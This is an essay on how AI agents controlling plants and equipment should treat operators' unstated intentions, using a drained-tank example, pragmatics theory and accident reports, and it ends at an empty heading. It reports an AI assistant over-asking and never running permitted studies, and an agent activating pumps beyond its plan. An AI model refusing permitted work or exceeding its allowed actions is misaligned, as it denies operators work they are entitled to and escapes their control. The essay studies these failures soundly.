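# How AI should act on operators' unstated intentions in safety-critical settings

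## What does an operator leave unsaid, and why does it matter?

People who run plants, vehicles, power grids and computer systems give short instructions and rely on the listener to supply the rest. Some of the listeners are now AI systems, mostly large language models: programs that learn from text and can also call software tools, and so can open a valve or delete a file. An operator, meaning the person in charge of the equipment or workflow who gives the AI its instructions, usually has unstated intentions as well as stated ones. These are things the operator wants, or wants avoided, that the instruction does not mention. The practical question is when the AI should fill such gaps itself and when it should stop and ask. (Some AI companies use "operator" for a business that deploys a model, which is a different sense of the word.)

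On a night shift at a chemical plant, the operator tells an AI that controls pumps and valves, "Drop the level in tank 2." The instruction doesn't specify a final level, speed or route, and tank 2 has two drain lines. The AI can easily infer the final level, because the plant's standing procedure sets it at 60 percent overnight and the operator very likely had that figure in mind or would accept it. The route is harder to infer. The crew normally drains through line A into a receiving vessel. According to the maintenance log, the day shift started a job on that vessel, and nobody has logged the job as finished. The vessel may be open, and someone may be working in it. Line B avoids the vessel but drains more slowly.

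The operator's six words fit three different cases. The operator may know about the job and assume that anyone would use line B tonight. The job may have ended at six without anyone updating the log. Or the operator may have forgotten about the vessel.

### Six kinds of gap

An instruction can leave different things open, and it helps to keep them apart because the answers come from different places.

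| Gap | What the instruction leaves open | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What to do | Open a drain, or cut the inflow and let the level fall |
| Target | Which particular object to act on | The operator named the tank but no drain line |
| Scope | How far the action should reach, within the target or beyond it | Whether the AI may also adjust the tank upstream |
| Constraint | Limits on how to do the task, such as a forbidden route or a required approval | Never drain into an open vessel |
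| Timing | When to start and how fast to go | Now or after the current batch, quickly or slowly |
| Stopping point | What counts as done | 60 percent, if the procedure applies |

Research on software uses a shorter list. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that do software operations work by varying three things in their instructions: how clear the action is, how certain the target is, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one. The researchers took these from a US government model for deciding whether to authorize a request, reasoning that nobody can act safely with less. They leave instructions with missing information about timing or policy to later work. For pumps and valves, those omissions need to be addressed now, because a correct action at the wrong speed can still do damage.

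Their contained-or-shared distinction concerns how widely the harm from a mistaken action spreads and how hard it is to undo, which papers on software call the blast radius. This determines how much the gaps in the sentence matter, but it seems better to treat it as a property of the action than as one of those gaps, so the table leaves it out.

A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing target level because it leaves no visible gap in the instruction. "Drop tank 2 to 60 percent through line A, slowly, starting now" sounds complete, but it omits the constraint the operator would care about most. People seldom voice constraints that seem obvious to them, so an AI that checks only whether the sentence is complete will miss this kind of omission.

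Ambiguity is different from missing information. Words are ambiguous when they have several readings. If the site has two process units, each with its own tank 2, then "tank 2" is ambiguous. Information is missing when the words don't supply it, as with the final level. An AI can resolve an ambiguity by listing the possible readings and letting the operator choose, but it has to get missing information from a source such as a procedure, a sensor or a person. Missing information is often easier to notice. A command to a level controller needs a number, so a missing level leaves a visible empty field unless the software silently fills in a default, whereas an ambiguous phrase can produce a well-formed command for the wrong tank.

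She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as a property of the instruction and its context together. An instruction is underspecified when, even with the available context, it does not settle what the AI should do. The same sentence can therefore be clear one night and underspecified the next. The tank instruction mentions neither the level nor the drain line, but the procedure settles the level. Habit would normally settle the drain line too, but tonight the open log entry puts it in doubt.

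In the test that She and colleagues propose, each part of an action must trace back to evidence in the context. They describe three ways to fail it, with examples from office software. An agent can pick the wrong tool: the user says "request $30" and the agent sends money instead. It can pick the right tool but give it a value that nothing in the context supports. Or it can choose one reading of an open instruction without grounds, as when a user says to "handle" a request and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets. In the tank example, the figure of 60 percent traces to the procedure, but line A traces only to habit. Habit is evidence about what the operator usually wants, but it gives the AI no information about whether the vessel is closed.

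### What the AI can do about a gap

Before it does anything else the AI can look. Reading the log, the valve positions or a camera image takes none of the operator's attention, and it may close the gap. If a gap remains, there are roughly seven responses:

- Act. Open line A and drain to 60 percent without comment.
- Act on a stated assumption. Fill the gap and announce it, so that the operator can correct it: "Draining to 60 percent, as the night procedure says."
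- Read back. Repeat the instruction, with the gaps filled in where that helps, and hold until the operator confirms or corrects it.
- Ask. Put a clarification question to the operator, seeking the missing information or permission before acting: "Is the vessel on line A closed up?"
- Do only the reversible part. Cut the inflow, if the AI can safely restore it later, and leave both drains shut.
- Wait. Hold for information that is likely to arrive without a question, such as a closing entry in the log at shift change.
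- Refuse. Decline the action. This suits a case where the AI knows enough to see that the action is wrong, for instance if the log confirms that people are inside the vessel and the operator still says line A.

The AI can combine these responses by stating its assumption about the level and asking about the line in one message, then cutting the inflow while it waits for an answer. Waiting needs some care, because an operator in the control room who hears nothing may assume that the AI has finished and the level is already falling. Ji and colleagues sort the runs in which an agent took no action into asking, refusing and deferring. In the deferring runs, the agent analyzed, planned or rehearsed the task and then stopped without asking a clear question.

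Acting on stated assumptions seems like an easy middle course, and it has been documented on real equipment. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control platform for an X-ray beamline at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with a language-model agent that can move the hardware. A scientist asked for an automated scan over two axes and said default settings were fine for everything else. The agent ran the scan and listed the defaults it had used, including the number of starting points and the rule for choosing where to measure next. This was a simple case because the scientist had approved the use of defaults in advance.

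An AI can state assumptions only about the gaps it has noticed. A scientist on the same beamline used everyday names for the motors when asking the agent to build a control panel for moving samples, and the agent matched those names to registered devices. It flagged one match as doubtful but did not flag another that was wrong, and the scientist had to correct both.

Operators don't reliably notice what they leave unsaid. Over some 10 to 20 panel requests, Pandolfi and colleagues found that a scientist's first wording nearly always left something open, and that the scientist saw the gap only once the panel appeared on screen. These were informal sessions with a developer in the room, and the finding is an impression rather than a count. It suggests that telling operators to be more precise will help only to a limited extent. The scientists found the gaps because they could look at a draft,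 but an operator who asks an AI to open a drain valve has no draft to look at unless the AI first describes or simulates the action.

### Guessing wrongly and over-asking

An AI can make two opposite mistakes when an operator leaves something unsaid. It can guess, and drain tank 2 into an open vessel. Or it can over-ask, which means asking when the answer is already clear or too unimportant to justify the interruption. For example, it might ask "What level would you like?" when the procedure gives the level, and then "Shall I start now?"

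The costs fall differently. A wrong guess is usually harmless and occasionally terrible. An unnecessary question costs a few seconds, but the cost recurs at every instruction, and it can spoil the questions that matter. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code: users approve 93 percent of its permission prompts. The figure has two readings. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, or nearly all the prompts may have concerned actions that were fine. Neither is a good sign for the prompt that concerns the open vessel. (How to weigh the cost of a question against the cost of a wrong action is a matter of arithmetic, and the tank example can carry the numbers later.)

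*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant that studies whether a new power source or load can connect to an electricity grid. It runs simulations and recommends approval or rejection, but it does not operate the grid. Each study needs the connection point, the size in megawatts and the type of resource. An earlier version would assume a default for a missing input and go ahead. It took the right step on 2 of 15 requests that each lacked one input.

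Shamseldein then added a gate, ordinary code that runs before the language model and returns a question whenever a required input is missing. The score on those requests rose to 15 out of 15. The assistant also made errors on complete requests. In a small pilot with OpenAI's GPT-4o, it responded to eight complete requests by asking for further confirmation and never ran a study. With DeepSeek-V3, the main model in the tests, it chose the right tool on 5 of 8 complete requests to connect a load and 6 of 8 to connect generation. Shamseldein attributes most of those misses to the cautious clarification policy.

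The samples are tiny, and a perfect score is almost guaranteed when fixed code does the checking. Still, a list of mandatory inputs is an easy and reliable way to prevent one kind of guessing, though it catches only the gaps somebody thought to list. For tank 2, a gate could require a level and a drain line, and an operator who answered "60 percent, line A" would pass it. The gate would not require the operator to say whether the receiving vessel is closed until somebody added that to the list.

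### Where AI already stands between operators and equipment

Such a system may advise, as Grid-Mind does, or act, and the difference matters a good deal. When it advises, a person reads the output before any valve moves, and that person may know about the vessel.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant on a reactor-cooling testbed at Texas A&M University. The testbed copies the cooling loops of a small reactor, with four electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, answered operators' questions. It received live sensor readings, the operating limits and forecasts from a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the real testbed). It had no tools, so it could not control the heaters or pumps. A separate neural network forecast the control signals.

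Lim and colleagues write that in ambiguous scenarios the assistant asked for more information and did not make assumptions, but they give no count. In the exchange they print in full, it seems to have made at least one assumption. The operator supplied an idle rig's current readings and the twin's forecast for after a power increase. The assistant described the idle temperatures as "lower than expected" and a sign of insufficient heating, because it had judged the current readings against the forecast. An operator would probably disregard this error, which is the advantage of an assistant that only advises.

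In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) went further and let language-model agents choose the pump and valve actions, though only in simulation. One of their two plants resembles the tank example, with four connected tanks, a main pump and a bypass. After a fault, one agent picked a recovery path and another picked the equipment to switch on. The system then simulated the plan and checked it against the plant's interlocks (rules that block unsafe combinations of equipment states) before approving it. If no plan passed in time, the system handed control to a safety fallback. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agents recovered the four-tank plant in 60 of 60 runs and the second plant, a stirred-tank reactor, in 28 of 30. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, they recovered the four-tank plant in 51 of 60 runs and the reactor in 23 of 30.

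On the four-tank plant, neither model ever left out a pump or valve that the recovery needed, but the weaker one activated extra ones. When the main pump was degraded, 71 of the weaker model's 184 activations were not in the plan, because it kept starting that pump. In terms of the gaps above, this is an error of scope. The same model also made errors about routes, sometimes sending liquid through the bypass after a sensor failed although the normal route was still usable. Each run started with a fault signal rather than an operator's instruction, and a detailed database of the plant supplied the context. The results therefore show how well a model fills gaps from plant knowledge, but provide little evidence of how well it understands a person.

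Agents have also begun to act on working industrial plants. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026) gives Honeywell's own account of a live proof of concept at a petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi, where a control system makes automated decisions as well as recommendations. In Korea, Joo and Kim (*Narrow and Deep*, 2026) let agents change setpoints on a real air-handling plant through a software layer that blocked 25 of the 61 commands it received.

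## How do people work out what a speaker meant but did not say?

Operators tend to phrase instructions to an AI as they would for a colleague. A colleague on the night shift who heard "Drop the level in tank 2" would know that the operator meant to 60 percent. For more than half a century, philosophers, linguists and psychologists have studied how listeners do this, mostly in everyday talk and hardly at all in control rooms. But they have spelled out what a listener has to assume to work out what was left unsaid, and an AI can check those assumptions one at a time.

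### Grice's account

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) separates what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys. In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet." The listener gathers something the speaker didn't say, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to be tempted. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys without saying it.

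Listeners can work out what a speaker implied because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each speaker contributes what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice sorted the more specific rules, which he called maxims, into four groups. He saw talk as one kind of purposeful activity, so he matched each group with an example of physical help.

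| Maxims | What a speaker should do | Grice's example of physical help | In the tank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | Handing over four screws when the repair needs four | The operator gives no figure, because the procedure has one |
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Passing sugar for a cake, not salt | The operator has reason to think the level should come down |
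| Relation | Be relevant | Not offering a good book to someone mixing ingredients | The instruction concerns tonight's work |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Making plain what you are contributing, and getting on with it | The operator uses the crew's usual name for the tank |

Grice also gives a general pattern for working out an implicature. Applied to the level in tank 2, it runs like this:

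1. The operator told the AI to drop the level and gave no figure.
2. Nothing suggests that the operator has stopped cooperating.
3. A cooperative operator would omit the figure only if the AI already had it, and the figure it has is the procedure's 60 percent.
4. The operator knows that the AI can work this out.
5. The operator has done nothing to block the conclusion, such as adding "lower than usual tonight."
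6. So the operator meant 60 percent.

A listener may grasp what a speaker meant intuitively. But Grice counts that meaning as a conversational implicature only if an argument could replace the intuition. The provenance test used by She, Liang and Kang similarly requires each part of an AI agent's action to trace back to evidence.

The same pattern gives different answers for the drain line, depending on what the operator knows. A cooperative operator who hasn't read the maintenance log and names no line means line A, as usual. One who has read it, and assumes that the AI has too, means line B. The AI can read the log, but it can't learn from the log what the operator knows.

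Grice says a listener works out what a speaker meant from the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge. All of these must be available to both people, and both must know or assume that they are. This condition holds for the level, but nobody has established that it holds for the drain line. Grice accepts that when several explanations would make sense of a remark, what the speaker conveyed may be indeterminate among them. That does little harm in conversation, but an AI has to choose which of the two valves to open.

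A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting what they literally said. "Drop the level in tank 2, but don't stop at 60" withdraws the usual figure and is still a sensible instruction, whereas "Drop the level in tank 2, but don't lower it" contradicts itself. The figure was never part of what the words meant. The listener inferred it by assuming that the operator was speaking in the usual way, and a further remark or the context can remove that assumption. An AI should therefore keep what it inferred separate from what the operator said, and give up an inference on weaker evidence than it would need to doubt the operator's words. The open log entry is a good reason to doubt the inference about line A, but not that the operator wants a lower level.

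Grice used invented examples, and he wrote his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information. He acknowledged that the maxims needed to be broadened to cover talk that directs other people's actions, such as an operator's instructions.

### Requests that don't look like requests

Operators sometimes phrase orders as questions or statements, such as "Can you bring tank 2 down?" or "Tank 2's looking high." In 1975, the philosopher John Searle explained such indirect requests through the conditions a request must meet: the hearer can do the thing, the speaker wants it done, the words concern a future act by the hearer, and the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to act. "Can you pass the salt?" literally asks about the first condition, the hearer's ability. At a dinner table that ability is obvious, so the hearer infers that the speaker wants the salt.

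"Drop the level in tank 2" is a direct request, like "Open the window" in Ruytenbeek's *Indirect Speech Acts*, so the AI has no hidden request to uncover. Searle's conditions are still useful, because an operator who gives an order assumes the listener can carry it out. If line A is unsafe and line B is too slow to finish before the next batch, that assumption is false, and the AI should report the problem instead of doing the nearest thing it can.

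A sentence's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it is an order. Ruytenbeek gives examples of imperatives that request nothing, such as "Enjoy your trip." In a control room, "Open line A tonight and you'll flood the vessel" is a warning, though it begins like an order. A question can also be a request. An operator who types "can you drain tank 2 through line A" may want the tank drained, or may only want to know whether the line is free. "Please" before the verb would show that it was a request, since people don't put it there when they are only asking about ability. Without "please", the AI can answer the question and leave the valve shut until the operator confirms.

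### Stopping at the first good reading

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, keep Grice's idea that listeners infer a speaker's intentions from evidence, but they drop the cooperative principle and the maxims. For them, a remark is relevant to a listener when it combines with what the listener already knows to yield worthwhile conclusions. It is more relevant the more such conclusions it yields and the less mental effort it takes. Speaking to someone leads them to presume that the words are worth the effort and are the most relevant ones the speaker was able and willing to produce. The listener then tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that meets those expectations.

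This account plausibly explains how a good colleague understands a terse command, and how a colleague could misread one and flood a vessel. Line A comes to mind first because the crew always uses it. It makes the instruction workable, so the colleague stops searching, perhaps before remembering the log entry. Wilson and Sperber call the first satisfactory reading the most plausible one in the absence of contrary evidence, but say it may well be false. An AI has less excuse than a tired colleague for stopping early, since it can check a log for contrary evidence with very little effort.

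They also argue that a speaker who wants to be understood should leave only one satisfactory reading, because choosing between two takes the listener unnecessary effort. If an AI finds two readings that both work, the operator has probably overlooked one of them, so the AI has reason to ask, even when one reading looks somewhat more likely.

The operator may have overlooked a reading despite having all the facts. *Relevance Theory*, a later survey by Wilson (2016), describes an experiment in which Van der Henst, Sperber and Politzer gave people pairs of statements and asked what followed. When the statements were "A is taller than B" and "C is taller than B," 43 percent answered that nothing followed, although any pair of statements has endless valid consequences. When the pair gave an obvious ranking of all three, only 8 percent said so. Wilson's explanation is that people draw the conclusions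 they expect to be useful and ignore the rest. Height puzzles are very different from control-room work, but an operator could likewise read about the vessel at the start of the shift and never connect it with tank 2, because nobody was planning to drain the tank at the time.

### Common ground and the effort of checking

These inferences depend on common ground, which is what speaker and listener both know and know that they share. People have to keep updating it as they talk, a process that the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call grounding in *Grounding in Communication*. Nobody achieves perfect understanding, so people aim for understanding that is good enough for their purpose, and they set a higher standard when more is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of two people arranging to meet at a restaurant.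 A person who will be at the bar anyway needs less evidence that the message got through if it matters little whether the other is on time.

On this account, an instruction is complete only once the listener has given evidence of understanding it. Until then, the listener may not have noticed the message, may have noticed it without hearing it properly, or may have heard every word and misunderstood. The operator can't rule out these failures just because the listener doesn't object, so people look for positive evidence in a nod or an "uh huh," a fitting reply, or a partner's visible attention.

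When exact words matter, people repeat them. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number they had just heard more than 70 percent of the time. Control rooms and cockpits formalize this as the read-back. Repetition is good evidence that the listener heard the words, but weaker evidence that they understood them. An AI could repeat "tank 2" perfectly while thinking of the tank in the wrong unit. Describing an object in different words is a better way to confirm which one the speaker means. In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the listener replies "Joe Wright you mean?" An AI could similarly ask, "Tank 2, the one that feeds the dryer?"

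People share the effort of this checking. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that pairs of people try to minimize the total work they do between them. The speaker usually offers a simple phrase, and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. A short instruction is therefore a sensible way to start, provided the listener speaks up when it isn't enough. But treating silence as acceptance is risky for an AI that states its assumptions. If it announces "Draining through line A" and hears nothing, human convention suggests that the operator agrees, but the operator may be on the telephone and not have noticed the message.

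Checking that a listener has understood takes more effort in some media than in others. Clark and Brennan discuss a study by Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump, some by telephone and some by keyboard. On the telephone, a tutor would mention "a little plastic blue cap," wait for a "Yep," and only then say where it went. At the keyboard, tutors identified the part and gave the instruction in a single message. They checked less often because typing and switching turns took more work. Clark and Brennan therefore expect more misunderstandings over a keyboard, and more work to repair them. Email has the further problem that an unanswered message may be lost, unread, misunderstood or deliberately ignored. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, people also often leave repairs unfinished in written threads.

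An operator typing to an AI is at a keyboard too, but the AI composes text with almost no effort, while the operator still has to read it and type an answer. Minimizing their joint effort therefore means giving the AI nearly all the work. It should look up what it can, narrow the problem down, and ask a question that the operator can answer in a word or two.

### How people ask when they haven't understood

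In conversation, listeners often signal a problem with what someone has just said, and the speaker fixes it. Linguists call this repair. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 such signals in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes.

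The signals were mostly of three types, which all 12 languages share. The listener can leave the problem open ("Huh?"), ask about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). People chose the most specific type they could. The estimated probability of an open signal was 39 percent in ordinary conditions, 78 percent when noise had interfered, and 76 percent when the listener had been busy with something else. If a first attempt failed, people usually became more specific.

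A listener who asks a specific question uses more words, but the speaker can then use fewer. After "Huh?" the speaker has to repeat everything, whereas if the listener offers an interpretation, the speaker can just say "yeah." The question and its answer together were about as long as the remark they repaired. Dingemanse and colleagues see a degree of altruism in asking specific questions, since a selfish listener would always say "Huh?" and leave the work to the speaker.

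For the tank, the equivalents are "What do you mean?", "Which drain line?" and "Shall I use line B?" An AI that reads typed text doesn't have to deal with noise, so it has little reason to ask the first question, which is the vaguest. The third is the most specific, but it is also the easiest to approve without thinking. An operator who is asked "Line A, as usual?" may answer out of the same habit that made the AI doubtful. A better question includes the reason for asking: "The log shows the vessel on line A open for work. Shall I use line B?"

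A rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes shows that interrupting to ask is normal and tolerated. It isn't a target for a control room, because relatives chatting over a meal lose little when interrupted, and many of their repairs concern misheard words. The recordings also can't show how often a listener misunderstood and nobody noticed, which is more dangerous for an operator.

### When is it justified to fill a gap?

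Taken together, these accounts imply that an AI can fill a gap as a good colleague would when the following hold:

- The operator is cooperating and knows the relevant facts.
- The operator and the AI see the same situation, and each has reason to think so.
- The usual reading still fits what is happening now.

Shift changes undermine the assumption that the operator is informed, because the night operator may not have heard about the job on the receiving vessel. Such an operator is fully cooperative, but the AI can't infer from the missing drain line whether the vessel is closed. In a similar case from Grice, a stranded driver is told there is a garage around the corner and infers that it is open, or at least may be. If the garage is closed, the driver understood the speaker correctly but still has no gas. An AI that opens line A for an operator who has forgotten the vessel is in the same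 position. It can guard against this by checking whether the operator has acknowledged the log entry.

Remote displays undermine the shared view. An operator in a control room sees a tank's level and some valve positions, but not the open hatch and the tools beside it that someone standing there would see. The AI has the log, and neither it nor the operator knows for certain what the other is looking at. Gergle et al. (2004) recount in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* that early experiments suggested seeing a conversation partner did little to help people talk about objects. Later researchers studied views of the work itself instead of the partner's face. Putting the log entry and the planned valve positions on the operator's screen seems more useful than a longer conversation about them.

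Outdated information makes the usual interpretation less reliable. The crew got used to line A when the vessel was normally closed. The log can also be out of date, in which case the AI will distrust a safe line. Even the 60 percent would be in doubt if the plant had revised its procedure last week and the AI had an old copy. So the AI needs to know the age of each piece of information it relies on.

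These pairings are loose, since a shift change can also leave the operator and the AI with different beliefs about the plant, and a frozen display also gives stale information. On the facts given, the level passes every check, so the AI can fill it in without asking. The AI should ask about line A, which doesn't clearly pass any of them.

### What if the operator was hurried or didn't know?

One might object that this reads too much into an omission. The operator who named no drain line may have been in a hurry or may not have known which line was safe, and in either case the omission would not mean that the operator intended a default.

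Grice's account allows for a speaker's ignorance. In one of his examples, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is plainly too vague, and the best explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town. There, the question made the missing detail conspicuous, but nobody asked the operator about drain lines. By Grice's definition, there is an implicature only if the listener has to suppose that the speaker has the unstated thought in mind. An operator who never considered the drain line hasn't conveyed anything about it, so an AI that picks line A is predicting what the operator would say if asked. The prediction may be good, but it rests on past behavior, and the AI shouldn't treat the instruction as permission to pick line A.

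Wilson, using relevance theory, points out that a speaker who leaves out needed information may be conveying that they are unwilling to give it, not only that they can't. Grice's account can't allow for this, because withholding the information would breach the cooperative principle. An operator might leave out the route on purpose, so that whoever has the log open can choose it. None of these theories gives the odds that an omission is deliberate delegation rather than ignorance or an oversight, although later probabilistic models of inference are meant to.

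The part of the objection about haste is easier to answer. Clark and Brennan treat haste as a normal cause of incomplete remarks, because speakers try to avoid long pauses and listeners can help. In one of their examples, a speaker says "That tree has, uh, uh," the listener supplies "Tentworms," and the speaker confirms with "Yeah." An AI that fills a gap and immediately acts on it removes the speaker's chance to confirm. With the level, the AI can announce the figure and start, since an operator who wanted 70 percent has time to say so while the tank is still above it. With the drain line, the operator has to confirm before the valve opens.

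## What has gone wrong when people guessed, or waited to ask?

The tank with two drain lines is a made-up example, but investigators have reconstructed real accidents like it. At Texas City, at Tenerife and near New York, somebody's message was incomplete, and somebody else guessed the missing part wrongly or didn't notice that anything was missing. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, people on neighboring platforms asked for permission when the safe action was already clear. Because everyone involved was human, these cases are direct evidence about crews but only indirect evidence about AI.

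### Texas City, 2005: a one-line handover

On March 23, 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overflowed with flammable liquid during a start-up. The vapor exploded, killing 15 contract workers in or near trailers beside the unit and injuring 180 people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigated, identified two critical miscommunications that morning: a poor handover between shifts and a confused instruction about where to send the liquid.

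The tower was 170 feet tall and separated a liquid called raffinate into a light and a heavy product. After a month of maintenance, the night shift's lead operator began refilling the equipment from a small control room near the tower. He stopped when the level gauge read 99 percent, although the written procedure called for 50 percent. Operators routinely filled the tower higher than the procedure said because the level tended to drop during start-up, and too low a level could damage a furnace. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, so a reading of 99 percent should have meant the liquid was about 9 feet deep, but it was actually about 13 feet deep.

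The lead operator recorded no completed steps in the procedure, briefly described the work to the night operator in the central control room, and went home about an hour early. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) quotes the one-line entry in the central logbook as "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with," and elsewhere as "Packed raff with raff." ISOM was the unit's name, and "pack" is refinery slang for "fill." The entry did not include a level, a list of what was full or the next step.

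The day operator at the control board took the entry to mean that the night crew had filled only the tower, but they had also filled the heat exchangers, piping and other equipment around it. Asking at the handover would have helped only a little, because the night board operator hadn't done the filling and the lead operator, who had, was already gone. The day operator could have phoned the lead operator to find out what was full and what the gauge had read, but nobody knew the true level.

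This misreading probably mattered later in the morning. The day operator knew from experience that the tower's level drops as liquid flows out to fill the surrounding equipment. That equipment was already full, so there was less reason to expect a drop, but the operator believed the faulty gauge when it showed the level falling.

The confusion over routing came just before the restart. A lead operator on the day shift, who had plenty of other work, gave the instructions by telephone and radio, and nobody wrote them down. The CSB concluded from interviews that the exchange was rushed and vague. The lead operator meant that the tanks for light raffinate were full, so the light product should go to storage along with the heavy. The board operator thought the tanks for heavy raffinate were full, so no heavy product should go to storage. Operators outside set their valves as the lead operator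 intended, but the board operator closed the valve that let heavy raffinate out of the tower.

Asking "Heavy or light?" would have exposed the difference. So would reading the instruction back with its consequence, such as "So I feed the tower and keep the bottom outlet shut?" A tower can't take in liquid for long if most of that liquid has no way out, so an instruction that seems to require this is a good reason to ask.

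Checking the storage-area log might have made matters worse, because the previous night's entry said a heavy raffinate tank was filling up, which matched the board operator's understanding of the instruction. Asking the right manager would have revealed more. That morning's meeting of shift directors had ended with the understanding that this section would not start at all, because they believed the storage tanks were full. Nobody told the crew this, and a supervisor who had arrived late and had not spoken to anyone from the night shift told them to go ahead.

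Feed began flowing into the tower again at 9:51 a.m., but heavy raffinate did not start leaving until 12:59 p.m. During that time, the board operator watched the gauge reading fall while the tower filled.

| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level, as the CSB later calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
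| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the gauge was wrong. At about 20,000 barrels a day, three hours of feed is roughly 110,000 gallons, enough to fill some 120 feet of the tower. A flow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even after subtracting that, the level should have risen by about 95 feet. The control system put the inflow and the outflow on separate screens and didn't calculate the balance, and the procedure didn't tell the operator to calculate it. An AI with access to both numbers could do so continuously without interrupting anyone.

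The operator eventually opened the outlet, but by then opening it did some harm. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in, which helped push the contents over the top. The tower overflowed at 1:14 p.m., and the vapor ignited six minutes later.

Other failures contributed besides the two bad conversations. Operators had reported the faulty level gauge before the start-up, but supervisors put off the repair. A backup alarm never sounded. The sight glass, meant for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years. The one supervisor who knew the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of it took over. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even without a start-up. The operator was also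 in the habit of holding the level high to protect the furnace, which was a second reason to keep the outlet shut. Even a clear answer about the tanks might therefore not have got the valve open in time.

### Tenerife, 1977: "We are now at take-off"

On March 27, 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan Am Boeing 747 collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people. A bomb at another airport had diverted both planes there. Parked aircraft blocked the usual taxi route, so the two 747s had to taxi along the runway, and low cloud hid them from the control tower.

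The KLM plane reached the end of the runway and turned around. The copilot pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control, and the captain told him to ask for it. The copilot radioed that the plane was "ready for takeoff" and waiting for "our ATC clearance." A crew needs separate permissions for its route and for takeoff. The controller gave the route, in a message that included the words "right turn after takeoff." Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) concluded that the captain decided to take off as soon as he heard this message. He released the brakes while the copilot was still reading the route back, and the copilot finished with "We are now at take-off."

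The controller had not given permission to take off and understood the copilot to mean that the plane was in position and waiting. He answered "Okay," and about two seconds later, "Stand by for take-off ... I will call you." At the same moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the overlapping transmissions produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, quotes a footnote from the Spanish investigation. When the Spanish, American and Dutch teams first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood that the KLM plane was taking off. They already knew about the accident, so it is hard to fault the controller for not hearing any ambiguity.

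If the controller had asked "Are you moving?", the crew's answer would have revealed the error. The collision came 29 seconds after his "Okay". His "stand by" would have corrected the misunderstanding if the crew had taken it in, but they never acknowledged it and he didn't press them to.

The KLM flight engineer heard the Pan Am crew say they would report when they were clear of the runway, and asked his captain, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain said "Oh, yes," and the planes collided about 13 seconds later. The engineer had asked the right question, but the captain was guessing. The Pan Am crew knew the answer, and the tower was waiting to hear it from them. The investigators suggested that the captain's great prestige may have kept his colleagues from objecting further.

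The Pan Am crew also asked. The controller had told them to leave the runway at the third exit on the left. They asked him to confirm "the third intersection," and he replied, "The third one, sir, one, two, three, third, third one." They had heard the number correctly but didn't know which exit to count as the first. NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript from the American television series, notes that the exit named Charlie 3 required a turn of roughly 135 degrees, while Charlie 4 was much easier for a 747. The plane passed Charlie 3. Asking "Charlie 3 or Charlie 4?" would have settled the matter, but their question and the answer both repeated the ambiguous "third." The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation faulted them for not checking but added that it made little difference, because they had twice told the tower they were still on the runway.

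The KLM captain was also short of time. New Dutch rules set rigid limits on crews' working hours, with possible prosecution for exceeding them, and the weather was getting worse. Both gave him more reason to avoid further delay, including the time it would take to ask for permission to take off.

### Avianca 52, 1990: asking for "priority"

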